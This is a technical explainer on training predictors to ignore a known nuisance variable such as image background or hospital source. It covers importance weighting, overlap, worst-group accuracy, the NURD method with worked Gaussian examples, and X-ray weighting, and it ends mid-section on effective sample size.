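# Training predictors to ignore a known nuisance variable when its link to the label changes

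## What a nuisance variable is and why its link to the label misleads

In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and penguins usually stand on snow. A program trained on such photographs to tell the two animals apart can classify most of them correctly from the ground alone, but it will then fail on a cow standing on snow. The background is a nuisance variable. It helps predict the label in the training data, but it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow, and its link to the label may be different where the program is used. Researchers have several ways to train a predictor to ignore such a variable, provided they know in advance which variable it is.

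The failure is easy to produce. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image-recognition service for three photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for the third photograph it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also measured the effect using automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier misidentified the animal in 19% of new images from the cameras that had supplied its training data, and in 41% of images from cameras elsewhere in the region, although the overall mix of species was similar. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier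 that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Why the best predictor for the training data uses the background

The label y is what the predictor has to predict, here cow or penguin. The covariates x are its input, here the pixels. The nuisance z is the background. Someone has to record z for every training image, but the finished predictor receives only x. Other papers use different names for z. *NeuronTune* (2025) calls it a "spurious attribute", *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it a "confounder label", and *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues,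 2022) calls it an "auxiliary label".

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples and a loss ℓ that is large when a prediction is bad, ERM picks the predictor f with the smallest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

The average treats every regularity in the data alike, whether it comes from the animal or from the ground under it.

Suppose the training data hold as many cows as penguins, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the penguins on snow. In one blurred photograph, the background is grass, and the animal's outline alone is three times as likely for a penguin as for a cow. Grass is nine times as likely for a cow as for a penguin. If outline and background are independent given the animal, Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios, and the odds are 9 × 1/3, or three to one for cow. A predictor that assigns cow a probability of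 75% is therefore right for this distribution, and one that ignored the grass would have a higher loss. But where 90% of the cows stand on snow and 90% of the penguins on grass, the odds of cow for the same photograph are 1/9 × 1/3, or one to twenty-seven. The predictor still assigns cow 75%, although the correct probability is below 4%.

More data from the same source would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the nine-to-one ratio. Networks also rely on the background when they don't need to. Makar and colleagues point out that a network may use the background even where the foreground object would be enough for the best possible accuracy, because the background is easier to represent. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two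 corners. Shape would have separated the two classes, but a standard fully connected network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once position was no longer correlated with shape.

### What may change and what stays fixed

Nobody can train a predictor to withstand every possible change, so the first job is to say which changes count. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, do this with what they call a nuisance-varying family, a set of distributions of the form

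p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) p_D(z|y) p(x|y,z),

where D stands for a particular place, time or collection of data. The first factor says how common cows are. The last says what a cow on snow looks like, or a penguin on grass. Neither carries the subscript D, so both are the same throughout the family. Only the middle factor, how often each animal appears on each background, differs from one member to the next.

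The assumption that p(y) and p(x|y,z) stay fixed may not hold. If p(y) shifts too and the new label frequencies are known, we can weight each training example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one, then proceed as before. A shift in p(x|y,z) is worse. A wildlife camera in a new place records backgrounds that the training data never contained, in addition to changing the link between old backgrounds and species. The rise in error from 19% to 41% therefore reflects both changes. Where the label depends on the covariates, as a rating may depend on the text of a review, the factorisation itself is doubtful.

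A predictor that is very accurate for one member of the family can do worse than chance for another. In the example above, a predictor that uses only the background classifies 90% of the animals correctly. After the reversal, it classifies 10% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

One member of the family has no link to exploit. The nuisance-randomised distribution is

p(y) p(z) p(x|y,z),

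in which each animal is equally likely to turn up on any given background. Makar and colleagues work with the same object under the name "unconfounded distribution". For p(z) the natural choice is the frequency of each background in the training data, though Puli and colleagues show that their results do not hinge on it so long as every background keeps some probability. For the blurred photograph the grass now favours neither animal, the odds are those of the outline alone, and the best predictor says "penguin" with 75% confidence. (When single features of x mix label and nuisance, balanced data are not enough, and training must also constrain the representation.)

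### Two routes to balanced data

The training data do not come from the nuisance-randomised distribution, so one has to imitate it. The cheaper way is to let some examples count for more than others. How much more follows in one line, in which p(y|z) is the training frequency of the label for a given nuisance value:

p(y) p(z) p(x|y,z) = [p(y) / p(y|z)] · p(y|z) p(z) p(x|y,z) = [p(y) / p(y|z)] · p(y, z, x).

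The right-hand side is the training distribution multiplied by the importance weight p(y)/p(y|z). If each example's loss is multiplied by its weight, the average loss over the training data estimates the loss under the nuisance-randomised distribution. The weight is small when the background makes an image's label likely and large when it makes the label unlikely. Makar and colleagues write the same weight as p(y)p(z)/p(y,z).

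Take 100 images with the proportions used so far.

| Group | Images | p(y) | p(y\|z) | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 25 |
| Cow on snow | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |
| Penguin on grass | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |
| Penguin on snow | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 25 |

Each group now counts as 25 images, so grass no longer helps predict the animal. But one cow on snow weighs as much as nine cows on grass, and the five photographs of cows on snow carry a quarter of the total training weight. With two backgrounds, p(y|z) can be found by counting. When z is richer, such as a strip of pixels, a model has to estimate p(y|z).

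The other method, generative nuisance randomisation, creates new data. It draws y and z independently, then generates x from a model of p(x|y,z). If it draws "cow" and "snow", the model generates a picture of a cow on snow. Like weighting, this is valid because p(x|y,z) is the same across the whole family, so a model fitted to the training data also holds for the balanced distribution. The method replaces the five heavily weighted photographs with any number of pictures, but their quality is limited by what the model could learn about cows on snow from five examples.

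### Overlap

Both routes need examples in every group, so every nuisance value must occur with every label in the training distribution. This condition is called overlap. Suppose the five cows on snow had been penguins on snow instead, which leaves 45 cows on grass, 5 penguins on grass and 50 penguins on snow. The formula gives these groups weights of 0.5, 5.5 and 0.55, and weighted counts of 22.5, 27.5 and 27.5. The total is 77.5. The missing 22.5 belong to cows on snow, but there are no images of cows on snow to weight, so every image on snow is still a penguin. If penguins on grass were missing too, all remaining weights would be equal and weighting would leave the proportions in the data unchanged.

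A generative model alone does no better, because its training data don't determine what it should draw for a combination that isn't in them. An assumption about structure can fill this gap. *SEDGE* (2026), a method for generating data for unseen combinations, requires that each value has appeared in some other combination, and then relies on structural properties of the data to extrapolate. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) makes the assumption explicit for classifiers. It assumes that the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term for the animal and one for the background, up to a constant for each group. Apart from those constants, the log-probability for a cow on snow is then the one for a cow on grass, minus the one for a penguin on grass, plus the one for a penguin on snow, so three groups determine the fourth. The paper also proves that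 one can extrapolate only to combinations that such sums can reach, which rules out a cow on snow if the data contain only cows on grass and penguins on snow.

In practice overlap is more often thin than absent. The concept comes from causal inference, where it means that every patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, study a strict version, in which that chance always lies between some η and 1 − η. If the label replaces the treatment and the nuisance replaces the patient's characteristics, strict overlap caps every weight at p(y)/η. In the four-group example η is 0.1 and the cap is 5, which is the weight of the two small groups. D'Amour and colleagues also show that under strict overlap no classifier can tell treated from untreated patients with accuracy above 1 − η. Predicting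 the label from the nuisance alone is therefore a useful check, since almost perfect accuracy means that overlap is almost gone. Overlap is more likely to be thin when z is detailed, because the full strip of pixels around an animal may almost identify it, while the single word "snow" leaves room for exceptions.

### A known nuisance and an environment label

Much of the research on this problem starts from different information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the data arrive in separate batches, or environments, such as photographs from two countries. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture in one country and 90% do in the other. Nobody has to record the background. The method looks for a representation of the images on which the same classifier is optimal in both countries. Because pasture is not equally strong evidence in both,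 the representation should leave it out. Pooling the two batches and running ERM would discard this difference between the countries.

The clue exists only if the link differs between the batches. If pasture had appeared 90% of the time in both countries, it would have looked as dependable as horns. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this condition explicitly, and its experiments deliberately vary the strength of the link across training sets.

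Recording the nuisance can replace collecting data from a second country. An environment is a whole distribution with its own link between z and y, so having several requires data from sufficiently different sources. A nuisance is a variable, and someone who knows the subject can name it from a single data set. Since p(x|y,z) is the same across the family, the five images of cows on snow from one source can represent cows on snow everywhere. The recorded values of z identify those five images, and computing the weights requires nothing more. But the person has to name the right variable. If a hospital's scanners leave a mark on the image that nobody recorded, weighting by some other variable may not remove its influence.

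Requiring one shared classifier across environments doesn't force a network to ignore the background if each nuisance value is treated as an environment, with all grass pictures in one batch and all snow pictures in the other. Puli and colleagues explain that these batches have no images in common, so the network can identify which batch a picture belongs to and apply a separate rule to each.

### Measuring reliance on the nuisance

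Average accuracy on data like the training data hides the problem almost completely. Kumar (2026) opens *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* by observing that models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) score well on average but fail wherever the correlation between the nuisance and the label does not hold. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, constructed Waterbirds, a widely used data set of birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. On data in those proportions, a predictor could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

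The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images that share both a label and a nuisance value. The background-only predictor averages 90% but has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues note that the highest expected loss over all mixtures of the groups equals the loss in the worst group. Likewise, the lowest accuracy over all mixtures equals the worst-group accuracy. Accuracy will therefore not fall below that figure when the link between animal and background changes, as long as the distribution of images within each group stays the same. Recent work such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses worst-group accuracy as the primary measure and reports average accuracy alongside it.

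Comparing accuracy across groups works only when the nuisance has few values. When z is a strip of pixels, nearly every image is its own group, and accuracy on the worst group is meaningless. A test set with the link reversed avoids this problem because the images don't have to be sorted into groups. If 90% of the cows in the training data are on grass, only 10% are in the test data, so the exceptions become the majority. A predictor that is right on 95% of the typical images and 55% of the exceptions scores 91% on a test set that resembles the training data (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55) and 59% on the reversed one. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the ground, since both succeed there.

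Reversing the link is a deliberately harsh test, and few real deployments will look like it. The test also fails to catch a predictor that has learned to associate grass with penguins, since that predictor would score very well on reversed data. A score on reversed data is therefore most informative alongside a score on data with the original link. A predictor that ignores the background should score about the same on both.

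## A synthetic example: when balancing the data is not enough

Balancing works for photographs of cows because the animal and the ground occupy different pixels. But the average brightness of a photograph depends on both the animal's coat and the snow around it, and balancing the data doesn't turn it into a measurement of the coat alone. Puli and colleagues show what goes wrong with such mixed features using a family of Gaussian distributions simple enough to work through by hand.

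### The Gaussian family

The label is now a number instead of a class, and each member of the family has its own value of a, which sets the link between label and nuisance:

y ~ N(0, 1)

z ~ N(ay, 0.5)

x₁ ~ N(y − z, 1.5)

x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.5)

The second argument is the variance. The nuisance tends to rise with the label when a = 1 and to fall as the label rises when a = −1. When a = 0 the two are independent, so this case serves as the nuisance-randomised distribution. Both covariates depend on both y and z.

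To see what a predictor can get out of x, write z = ay + δ, where δ is noise with variance 0.5. Then

x₁ = (1 − a)y + (e₁ − δ)

x₂ = (1 + a)y + (e₂ + δ),

where e₁ and e₂ are the noises with variances 1.5 and 0.5. The total noise has variance 2 in x₁ and 1 in x₂. The two totals are not independent, because δ enters both with opposite signs, which gives them a covariance of −0.5. The appendix in which Puli and colleagues do this calculation treats them as independent. The figures below are a recalculation with the covariance included, so they differ from the printed ones, although the paper's qualitative claims survive.

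Each predictor outputs a distribution for y, with a mean and a variance. Its score is the expected log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the density it gives to the true y. The baseline ignores x and always outputs N(0, 1). A predictor's gain is its score minus the baseline's, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), so a positive gain means that using x improved the prediction.

### Balanced data can still mislead

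At a = 1, Bayes' rule gives y a mean of (4x₁ + 16x₂)/39 and a variance of 7/39, or about 0.18, given x. Here x₁ contains no y, but it still gets some weight because its noise helps to cancel the δ in x₂. This predictor does 0.86 nats better than ignoring x. At a = −1, x₂ is pure noise and x₁ contains y, but the same predictor still gives x₂ four times as much weight as x₁, and it does 0.81 nats worse than ignoring x.

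The loss comes from overconfidence. At a = −1, the predictor's mean squared error is 0.78, but its predicted variance is only 0.18. Always guessing zero gives an error of 1, and the predictor's point guesses are worse than that only below a ≈ −1.4. Log-likelihood also penalizes the understated variance, so by that measure the predictor does worse than the zero guess from about a = −0.3 downwards.

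Fitting at a = 0, where the data are balanced, widens the range of a over which the predictor beats ignoring x, but that range is still limited. The best predictor at a = 0 has mean (6x₁ + 10x₂)/23 and variance 7/23, about 0.30. At a = −1 it does better than the predictor fitted at a = 1, gaining 0.37 nats over ignoring x. But it does worse than ignoring x when a is below about −2.1 or above about 5.6. The corresponding limits for the predictor fitted at a = 1 were −0.3 and 3.5.

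The table gives the gain over ignoring x, in nats, at five values of a. The last row is for a predictor whose only input is the sum x₁ + x₂.

| Predictor | a = 6 | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at a = 1 | −4.20 | 0.86 | 0.29 | −0.81 | −4.59 |
| Fitted at a = 0 | −0.15 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Uses only x₁ + x₂ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictor fitted at a = 0 relies on x₁ and x₂ both having a slope of 1 on y, which is true only at a = 0. At one edge, a = 6, the slopes are −5 and 7, and the predictor returns a mean of about 1.7y, which overshoots. At the other edge, a = −3, the slopes are 4 and −2, the two terms nearly cancel, and the mean is only 0.17y.

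Two details in the paper need correcting. The appendix gives −1 and 5 as the points beyond which the balanced predictor loses, but its formula gives −1.6 and 5.6 when the noise is independent. The main text describes x₁ as negatively correlated with the label at a = −2, but x₂ has the negative correlation there. The correlation for x₁ becomes negative above a = 1.

The spread of z in the balanced data matters too. Weighting data collected at a = 1 keeps the variance of z at 1.5 instead of 0.5. The best predictor then gives the two covariates more nearly equal weights, and by the same calculation it is safe over a wider but still limited range, from about −4.3 to 11.8.

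### Representations that leave nothing for the nuisance to add

The fault in the balanced predictor has a testable symptom. Suppose x₂ is large at a = 0. Then either y or z is large, so learning that z is large should lower one's estimate of y. Thus z gives information about y once x is known, even though y and z are independent beforehand. Knowing z as well as x would cut the remaining variance of y from 0.30 to 0.27.

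Puli and colleagues define a class of representations without this symptom. A representation is any function r(x) of the covariates, and it is uncorrelating if y and z stay independent given r(x) in the nuisance-randomised distribution.

The sum r = x₁ + x₂ qualifies. Adding the covariates cancels z and leaves 2y + e₁ + e₂, where the noise e₁ + e₂ has variance 2. The best predictor from r has mean r/3 and variance 1/3 for every a, so the last row of the table is constant. At a = 0, it does about 0.05 nats worse than using x₁ and x₂ separately.

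The definition includes some odd cases, such as a constant, which carries no information, and the difference x₂ − x₁, which equals 2z plus noise and contains no y. Any linear combination ux₁ + vx₂ with u ≠ ±v contains both y and z, so it is not uncorrelating. Although x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are each uncorrelating, the pair is not, because together they determine x.

The definition also explains why balancing was enough in the cow example. If the picture shows the background plainly, x already contains z, so being told z adds nothing and the full image is uncorrelating. Puli and colleagues prove that in such cases the predictor fitted to balanced data is minimax optimal within a sufficiently diverse family, meaning that no predictor fitted to another member has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

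### Why such a predictor never does worse than ignoring x

The guarantee holds for any uncorrelating representation and any member of the family. Here p⊥ is the nuisance-randomised distribution and r is short for r(x). The predictor is p⊥(y|r), the distribution of the label given the representation in balanced data.

Because r is uncorrelating, we may add z to the condition without changing anything, so p⊥(y|r) = p⊥(y|r, z). This holds for any z that can occur with that r, including the one that the test example happens to have. Bayes' rule then gives

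p⊥(y|r) = p(y) p(r|y,z) / E_{y′}[p(r|y′,z)],

where the average in the denominator runs over labels y′ drawn from p(y). In the balanced distribution p(y|z) is just p(y), so a had no chance to enter. Everything on the right is the same in every member of the family.

Now divide by p(y), take logarithms and average over the test distribution. The left side becomes the gain over ignoring x. On the right, y and z come from the test distribution, and r comes from p(r|y,z), which hasn't changed. So

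gain = E_{test y,z} KL[ p(r|y,z) ‖ E_{y′} p(r|y′,z) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities when the data come from the first. It is never negative, so the gain is never negative either. For x₁ + x₂, the two densities are N(2y, 2) and N(0, 6), and averaging the divergence over y gives ½ ln 3, the 0.55 nats in the table.

For the full x in the Gaussian family, the argument fails at its first step because z changes the prediction. The guarantee concerns log-likelihood, not accuracy. It requires overlap and holds only within the nuisance-varying family. It also applies only to the exact p⊥(y|r), which a trained network approximates.

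### Which uncorrelating representation is best

Even a constant representation never does worse than ignoring x, so this is a weak guarantee. Theorem 1 of the same paper gives a condition under which one uncorrelating representation beats all the others on every member of the family. An uncorrelating representation r* is maximally blocking if, in the balanced distribution, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about y once z and r* are known. In the animal example, r* would be the image of the animal with the background removed, because no other description of the animal adds information.

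The proof resembles the one above. For any uncorrelating r, the advantage of r* over r on a test distribution works out as

E_{test y,z,r} KL[ p(r*|y,z,r) ‖ p⊥(r*|z,r) ],

which again cannot be negative. On the balanced distribution itself this advantage equals I(y; r*) − I(y; r), where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. So r* also carries the most information about the label. The converse is what makes the theorem usable. If some other uncorrelating representation r′ carries as much information as r*, then r* adds nothing to r′ either, the argument runs in both directions, and the two perform equally well on every member. A learner can therefore maximise information on balanced data, which it can produce, and obtain the best predictor for distributions it has never seen. The number of legs would do as well as the whole animal for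 telling cows from penguins.

The theorem's assumption that a maximally blocking representation exists is stronger than it looks. In the Gaussian family, x₁ + x₂ is not maximally blocking. Given z, the covariates provide two separate measurements of y, x₁ + z with noise variance 1.5 and x₂ − z with noise variance 0.5. The best estimate of y gives the second measurement three times the weight of the first. Computing it requires x₂ − x₁ as well as z and x₁ + x₂. Still, x₁ + x₂ is the best linear uncorrelating representation, because the only alternatives are multiples of x₂ − x₁ and constants, which never do better than ignoring x.

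A stricter condition, joint independence, removes the need to assume that a maximally blocking representation exists. It requires the pair (y, r(x)) to be independent of z in the balanced distribution, so r(x) carries no information about z, either alone or combined with y. Puli and colleagues show in a lemma that the gain over ignoring x then equals I(y; r) on every member of the family. The jointly independent representation that is most informative about y is therefore the best of them throughout the family. The sum x₁ + x₂ is jointly independent of z, but the difference x₂ − x₁ is not.

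### From the theorem to a training objective

The method built on these results is Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NURD). It first produces balanced data, by weighting or by generating new examples, and then trains a representation on them. The direct way to write the second step is to maximise

E[log p_θ(y|r(x))] − λ I(y; z | r(x)),

with both terms computed on the balanced data. The first term rewards prediction, and maximising it is the same as maximising the information in r, because the uncertainty about y itself is fixed. The second is the mutual information between label and nuisance given the representation. It is zero exactly when r is uncorrelating. The number λ sets how much a violation costs.

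This objective has poor local maxima. Suppose training has reached x₂ − x₁, which satisfies the constraint perfectly but does not predict the label. To improve, it has to add some of x₁ + x₂, which carries information about the label, giving r = (x₂ − x₁) + s(x₁ + x₂) with a small s. Under the balanced distribution, the information gained about y and the conditional dependence between y and z are both roughly s²/2. For any λ above 1, the penalty on dependence outweighs the gain in information, so training stays where it is. Puli and colleagues plot the objective for λ = 20 and find local maxima at the multiples of x₂ − x₁ and global maxima at the multiples of x₁ + x₂. One could start with a small λ and raise it gradually, but the schedule would need tuning.

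NURD penalises joint dependence instead:

E[log p_θ(y|r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; z).

Now x₂ − x₁ incurs a large penalty because it shares about 0.35 nats of information with z, and training can immediately lower that penalty by changing the representation. In this family, for any λ, the objective rises steadily along a path from x₂ − x₁ to a multiple of x₁ + x₂, so training no longer gets stuck at x₂ − x₁.

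### A critic to measure the dependence

Mutual information is easy to compute for Gaussians but hard to compute for images, so NURD estimates it with a critic, a second network trained to distinguish real triples from shuffled ones. A real triple consists of the label, representation and nuisance of one example. A shuffled triple keeps the label and representation but replaces the nuisance with that of another example drawn at random. In the animal data, a real triple might contain the label "cow", the network's summary of the picture and the grass background. The shuffled version would replace the grass with the background of another picture.

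If the representation and label are jointly independent of z, shuffling makes no difference and the best possible critic is at chance. If the summary still reflects the grass, some shuffled triples won't fit together. With equal numbers of both kinds, the ideal critic's odds that a triple is real equal

p(y, r, z) / [p(y, r) p(z)],

and the average logarithm of these odds over real triples is the mutual information. In the weighting version of NURD, each triple enters with its example's importance weight, so that the critic judges dependence in the balanced distribution and not in the raw data.

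Training alternates between the two networks. The critic updates first, to keep up with the current representation, and the predictor then updates to predict y well while lowering the critic's log-odds. In their experiments, Puli and colleagues used a critic with a hidden layer of 16 units and trained it for one or two passes through the data per predictor update. A critic that is too weak or lags behind underestimates the dependence and leaves some of it in the representation. They used λ = 1 throughout, and they advise choosing the largest value at which training remains stable and the validation loss stays clearly better than the loss from ignoring x. Makar and colleagues avoid a second network by using the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance.

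### What NURD achieves on a classification version

For their experiment, Puli and colleagues made the label y binary, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and drew z ~ N(a(2y − 1), 1), x₁ ~ N(y − z, 9) and x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.01). The training set holds 10,000 examples at a = 0.5 and the test set 2,000 at a = −0.9. x₂ is a nearly noiseless measurement of y + z, and x₁ is a very noisy measurement of y − z. Cancelling z requires adding x₁ to x₂, which brings in the noise from x₁.

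The table shows the paper's measurements, averaged over ten random seeds, and two rows of calculated scores for the exact predictors.

| Predictor | Training link (a = 0.5) | Balanced | Test (a = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84% | not reported | 39% |
| NURD, generated data | 71% | 67% | 58% |
| NURD, weighted data | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Best predictor for balanced data, no penalty (calculated) | 84% | 73% | 44% |
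| x₁ + x₂ (calculated) | 63% | 63% | 63% |

ERM follows x₂ and falls below chance when the link reverses. Balancing the data is not enough to fix this. In the calculated row without a penalty, even the best predictor for unlimited, perfectly balanced data would classify only 44% of the test set correctly, because x₂ looks so precise that it gets most of the weight. Accuracy above 50% therefore comes from the penalty on the representation. The two ways of balancing the data give nearly the same results.

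For x₁ + x₂, the paper reports a test accuracy of 62%, close to the exact value of 63%, and both forms of NURD come within four points of it. But I'd be careful about calling the problem solved, even in this synthetic example.

A representation with no contribution from z would have the same accuracy in all three columns, as the sum does. NURD's accuracy falls from 71% to 58% across them, which suggests that its networks still mix in some of the nuisance. With λ = 1, the objective penalizes dependence but does not rule it out.

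### What joint independence can cost

Joint independence removes the bad resting points, but it also rules out some useful representations. Puli and colleagues prove the second point with an example. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z is a standard normal variable, independent of y in the balanced distribution. The covariates are the sign of z and a binary signal b. When z is negative, b equals 1 with probability 0.9 if y = 1 and 0.1 if y = 0. When z is positive, b equals 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the label.

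The sign of z is like the weather. On a clear day, the outline identifies the animal nine times out of ten, but in fog it gives no information. The weather alone doesn't indicate which animal is present, but it determines how much the predictor should rely on the outline.

The full covariates are uncorrelating here because they already contain the sign of z, and its size is irrelevant. A predictor that uses them is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in fog, so its accuracy on balanced data is 70%. Its outputs also distinguish the guesses it makes in fog from its more reliable answers in clear weather.

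A jointly independent representation must have the same relationship to the label for every value of z. In fog, x contains no information about the label, so the representation can't contain any either, and therefore it can't contain any in clear weather. If the representation is a deterministic function of x, it must be constant, and accuracy drops from 70% to 50%. Adding random noise to the representation wouldn't help, because the same argument applies.

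The example is extreme because the signal vanishes for half of the nuisance values. The loss should be smaller where z affects the quality of the signal only mildly. Counterfactual invariance means that a prediction would not change if the nuisance alone had been different. It implies joint independence in a nuisance-varying family, so it leads to the same loss.

### Several environments instead of a recorded nuisance

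The Gaussian family also shows how data from several environments can replace a recorded z. Suppose a learner has data from a = 1 and a = −1 and looks for a combination ux₁ + vx₂ that predicts y in the same way in both. The slope of the combination on y is 2v in one environment and 2u in the other. These are equal only when u = v, so the learner finds x₁ + x₂, up to scale, without seeing z.

Whether this works in general is the subject of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They study linear Gaussian models in which k of the d dimensions of x predict the label in a stable way, and the others carry a link to the label that differs between environments. Without that difference, no amount of data can identify the stable part. With it, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

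k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how far apart they are. Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the data required. The formula also needs the environments to differ in every unstable direction. The paper's general condition for this takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 when 4 of 20 dimensions are stable, although fewer can suffice when the problem has more structure.

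Even with enough data, finding the stable direction may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, in which exhaustive search finds this direction from a moderate number of examples but no efficient algorithm can. The proof openly assumes that a certain task of finding a hidden sparse direction is hard, and the problems add one unstable feature to that task. Without that feature, the hidden direction would be just as hard to find, so the theorem shows less about the difficulty of removing a spurious link than the paper's title suggests. For the same reason, recording the nuisance variable wouldn't make these problems easier.

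In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of covariates has the same non-zero best linear predictor in two environments, even when the data determine the invariant solution uniquely. Checking one set takes only two regressions, but 20 covariates form about a million sets. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm answers the question in every case. Selecting whole covariates can also miss invariant combinations of them. In the Gaussian family with a = 1 and a = −1, neither x₁, nor x₂, nor the two together has the same coefficients in both environments, but their sum does.

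Both hardness results are about worst cases. Zhou and colleagues list structures that make the task easy, such as one in which each unstable feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments and the stable features' correlations do not. In their simulations with 20 features, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features the learner found from 20%, the level expected from random picking, to 100%. When z is recorded, the learner does not have to search for features that stay stable across environments, but a network trained against a critic is not guaranteed to reach the best value of the NURD objective.

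## Chest X-rays from two hospitals: weighting with estimated probabilities

In the cow example, the weights came from counting images, which works only when the nuisance has few values. The traces a hospital leaves on an X-ray, such as scanner noise, overall brightness and the way technicians position patients, are harder to list, and most data sets record none of them. Puli and colleagues therefore gave NURD a strip of pixels as the nuisance and used a network to estimate p(y|z). Any error in that estimate affects the weights, and so the weighted data on which the predictor trains.

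### The data and the nuisance

The images come from CheXpert and MIMIC, two public collections of chest X-rays from different American hospitals. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images are from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones are from CheXpert. In the test data, the two collections are swapped. Half of the images in each set show pneumonia, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. There are 12,446 training images and 400 test images, all shrunk to 32×32 pixels.

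NURD uses a 4-pixel border around the image as its nuisance and never receives the name of the hospital. The border lies outside the lungs and should contain no sign of pneumonia. The predictor gets the whole image, both in training and in use.

Each border has a few hundred pixels, so almost no two images have the same one. This rules out comparing groups of images with the same nuisance value or dropping images from the larger groups. Weighting needs only the probability of each image's label given its border, which a network can estimate from images with similar borders.

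### Two ways to get the weights wrong

A flexible network can memorise its training data and assign probability 1 to each training image's actual label, whatever the border looks like. The weight p(y)/p(y|z) then equals p(y), which is 0.5 for every image here, so the weighting has no effect. Estimating p(y|z) by counting would have the same flaw, because a border that occurs only once appears with only one label.

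Cross-fitting addresses this problem. Puli and colleagues split the training data into five equal parts, or folds. For each fold, they trained a network on the other four and used it to compute the weights for that fold, so no image's weight came from a network trained on its label. The split should also keep all images of one patient together, since a network may learn to identify the patient. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, do this when they estimate similar weights from clinical notes.

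Cross-fitting stops memorisation, but the probabilities can still be miscalibrated, meaning they don't match the actual frequencies. Deep networks tend to give probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose that for a certain kind of border the more common label has a true probability of 0.9, but the network estimates 0.99. If the two labels are equally frequent overall, the weights are 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 for the common label and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for the rare one. The common label makes up 90% of these images, so its total weight is 0.9 × 0.505 = 0.45, while the rare label's is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The rare label therefore gets 5/5.45, or 92%, of the weight.

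If the network makes this mistake for both hospitals, the weighting turns data that link pneumonia to MIMIC in 90% of cases into data that link it to CheXpert in 92%. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates. The last column is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same variance.

| Estimate (true value 0.9) | Weight, common label | Weight, rare label | Average weight | Common label's share after weighting | Effective sample size |
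|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for whichever label the image has (memorised) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 69% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.526 | 10 | 1.47 | 32% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 50 | 5.45 | 8% | 12% |

An overconfident estimate does more harm here than a cautious one that is equally far off. An estimate of 0.8 leaves some of the original link in place, while an estimate of 0.95, only half as far from the true value, creates a reversed link of about the same strength. The average weight before any rescaling gives a rough check. Correct weights average exactly 1, because averaging p(y)/p(y|z) over the labels cancels p(y|z) and leaves the sum of the p(y), which is 1. An average far from 1, such as 5.45 or 0.5, shows that something is wrong, though an average of 1 doesn't prove that the weights are right.

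Puli and colleagues rescale their weights so that pneumonia keeps its original frequency. This would change nothing in the example. The weighted MIMIC images are 8% pneumonia and the weighted CheXpert images 92%, so pneumonia already makes up half of the total. Puli and colleagues also suggest that training losses that reward calibration, or averaging several networks, might give better probabilities.

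### How much data the weights leave

Even perfect weights have a cost. The effective sample size of n images with weights w is

(Σw)² / Σw².

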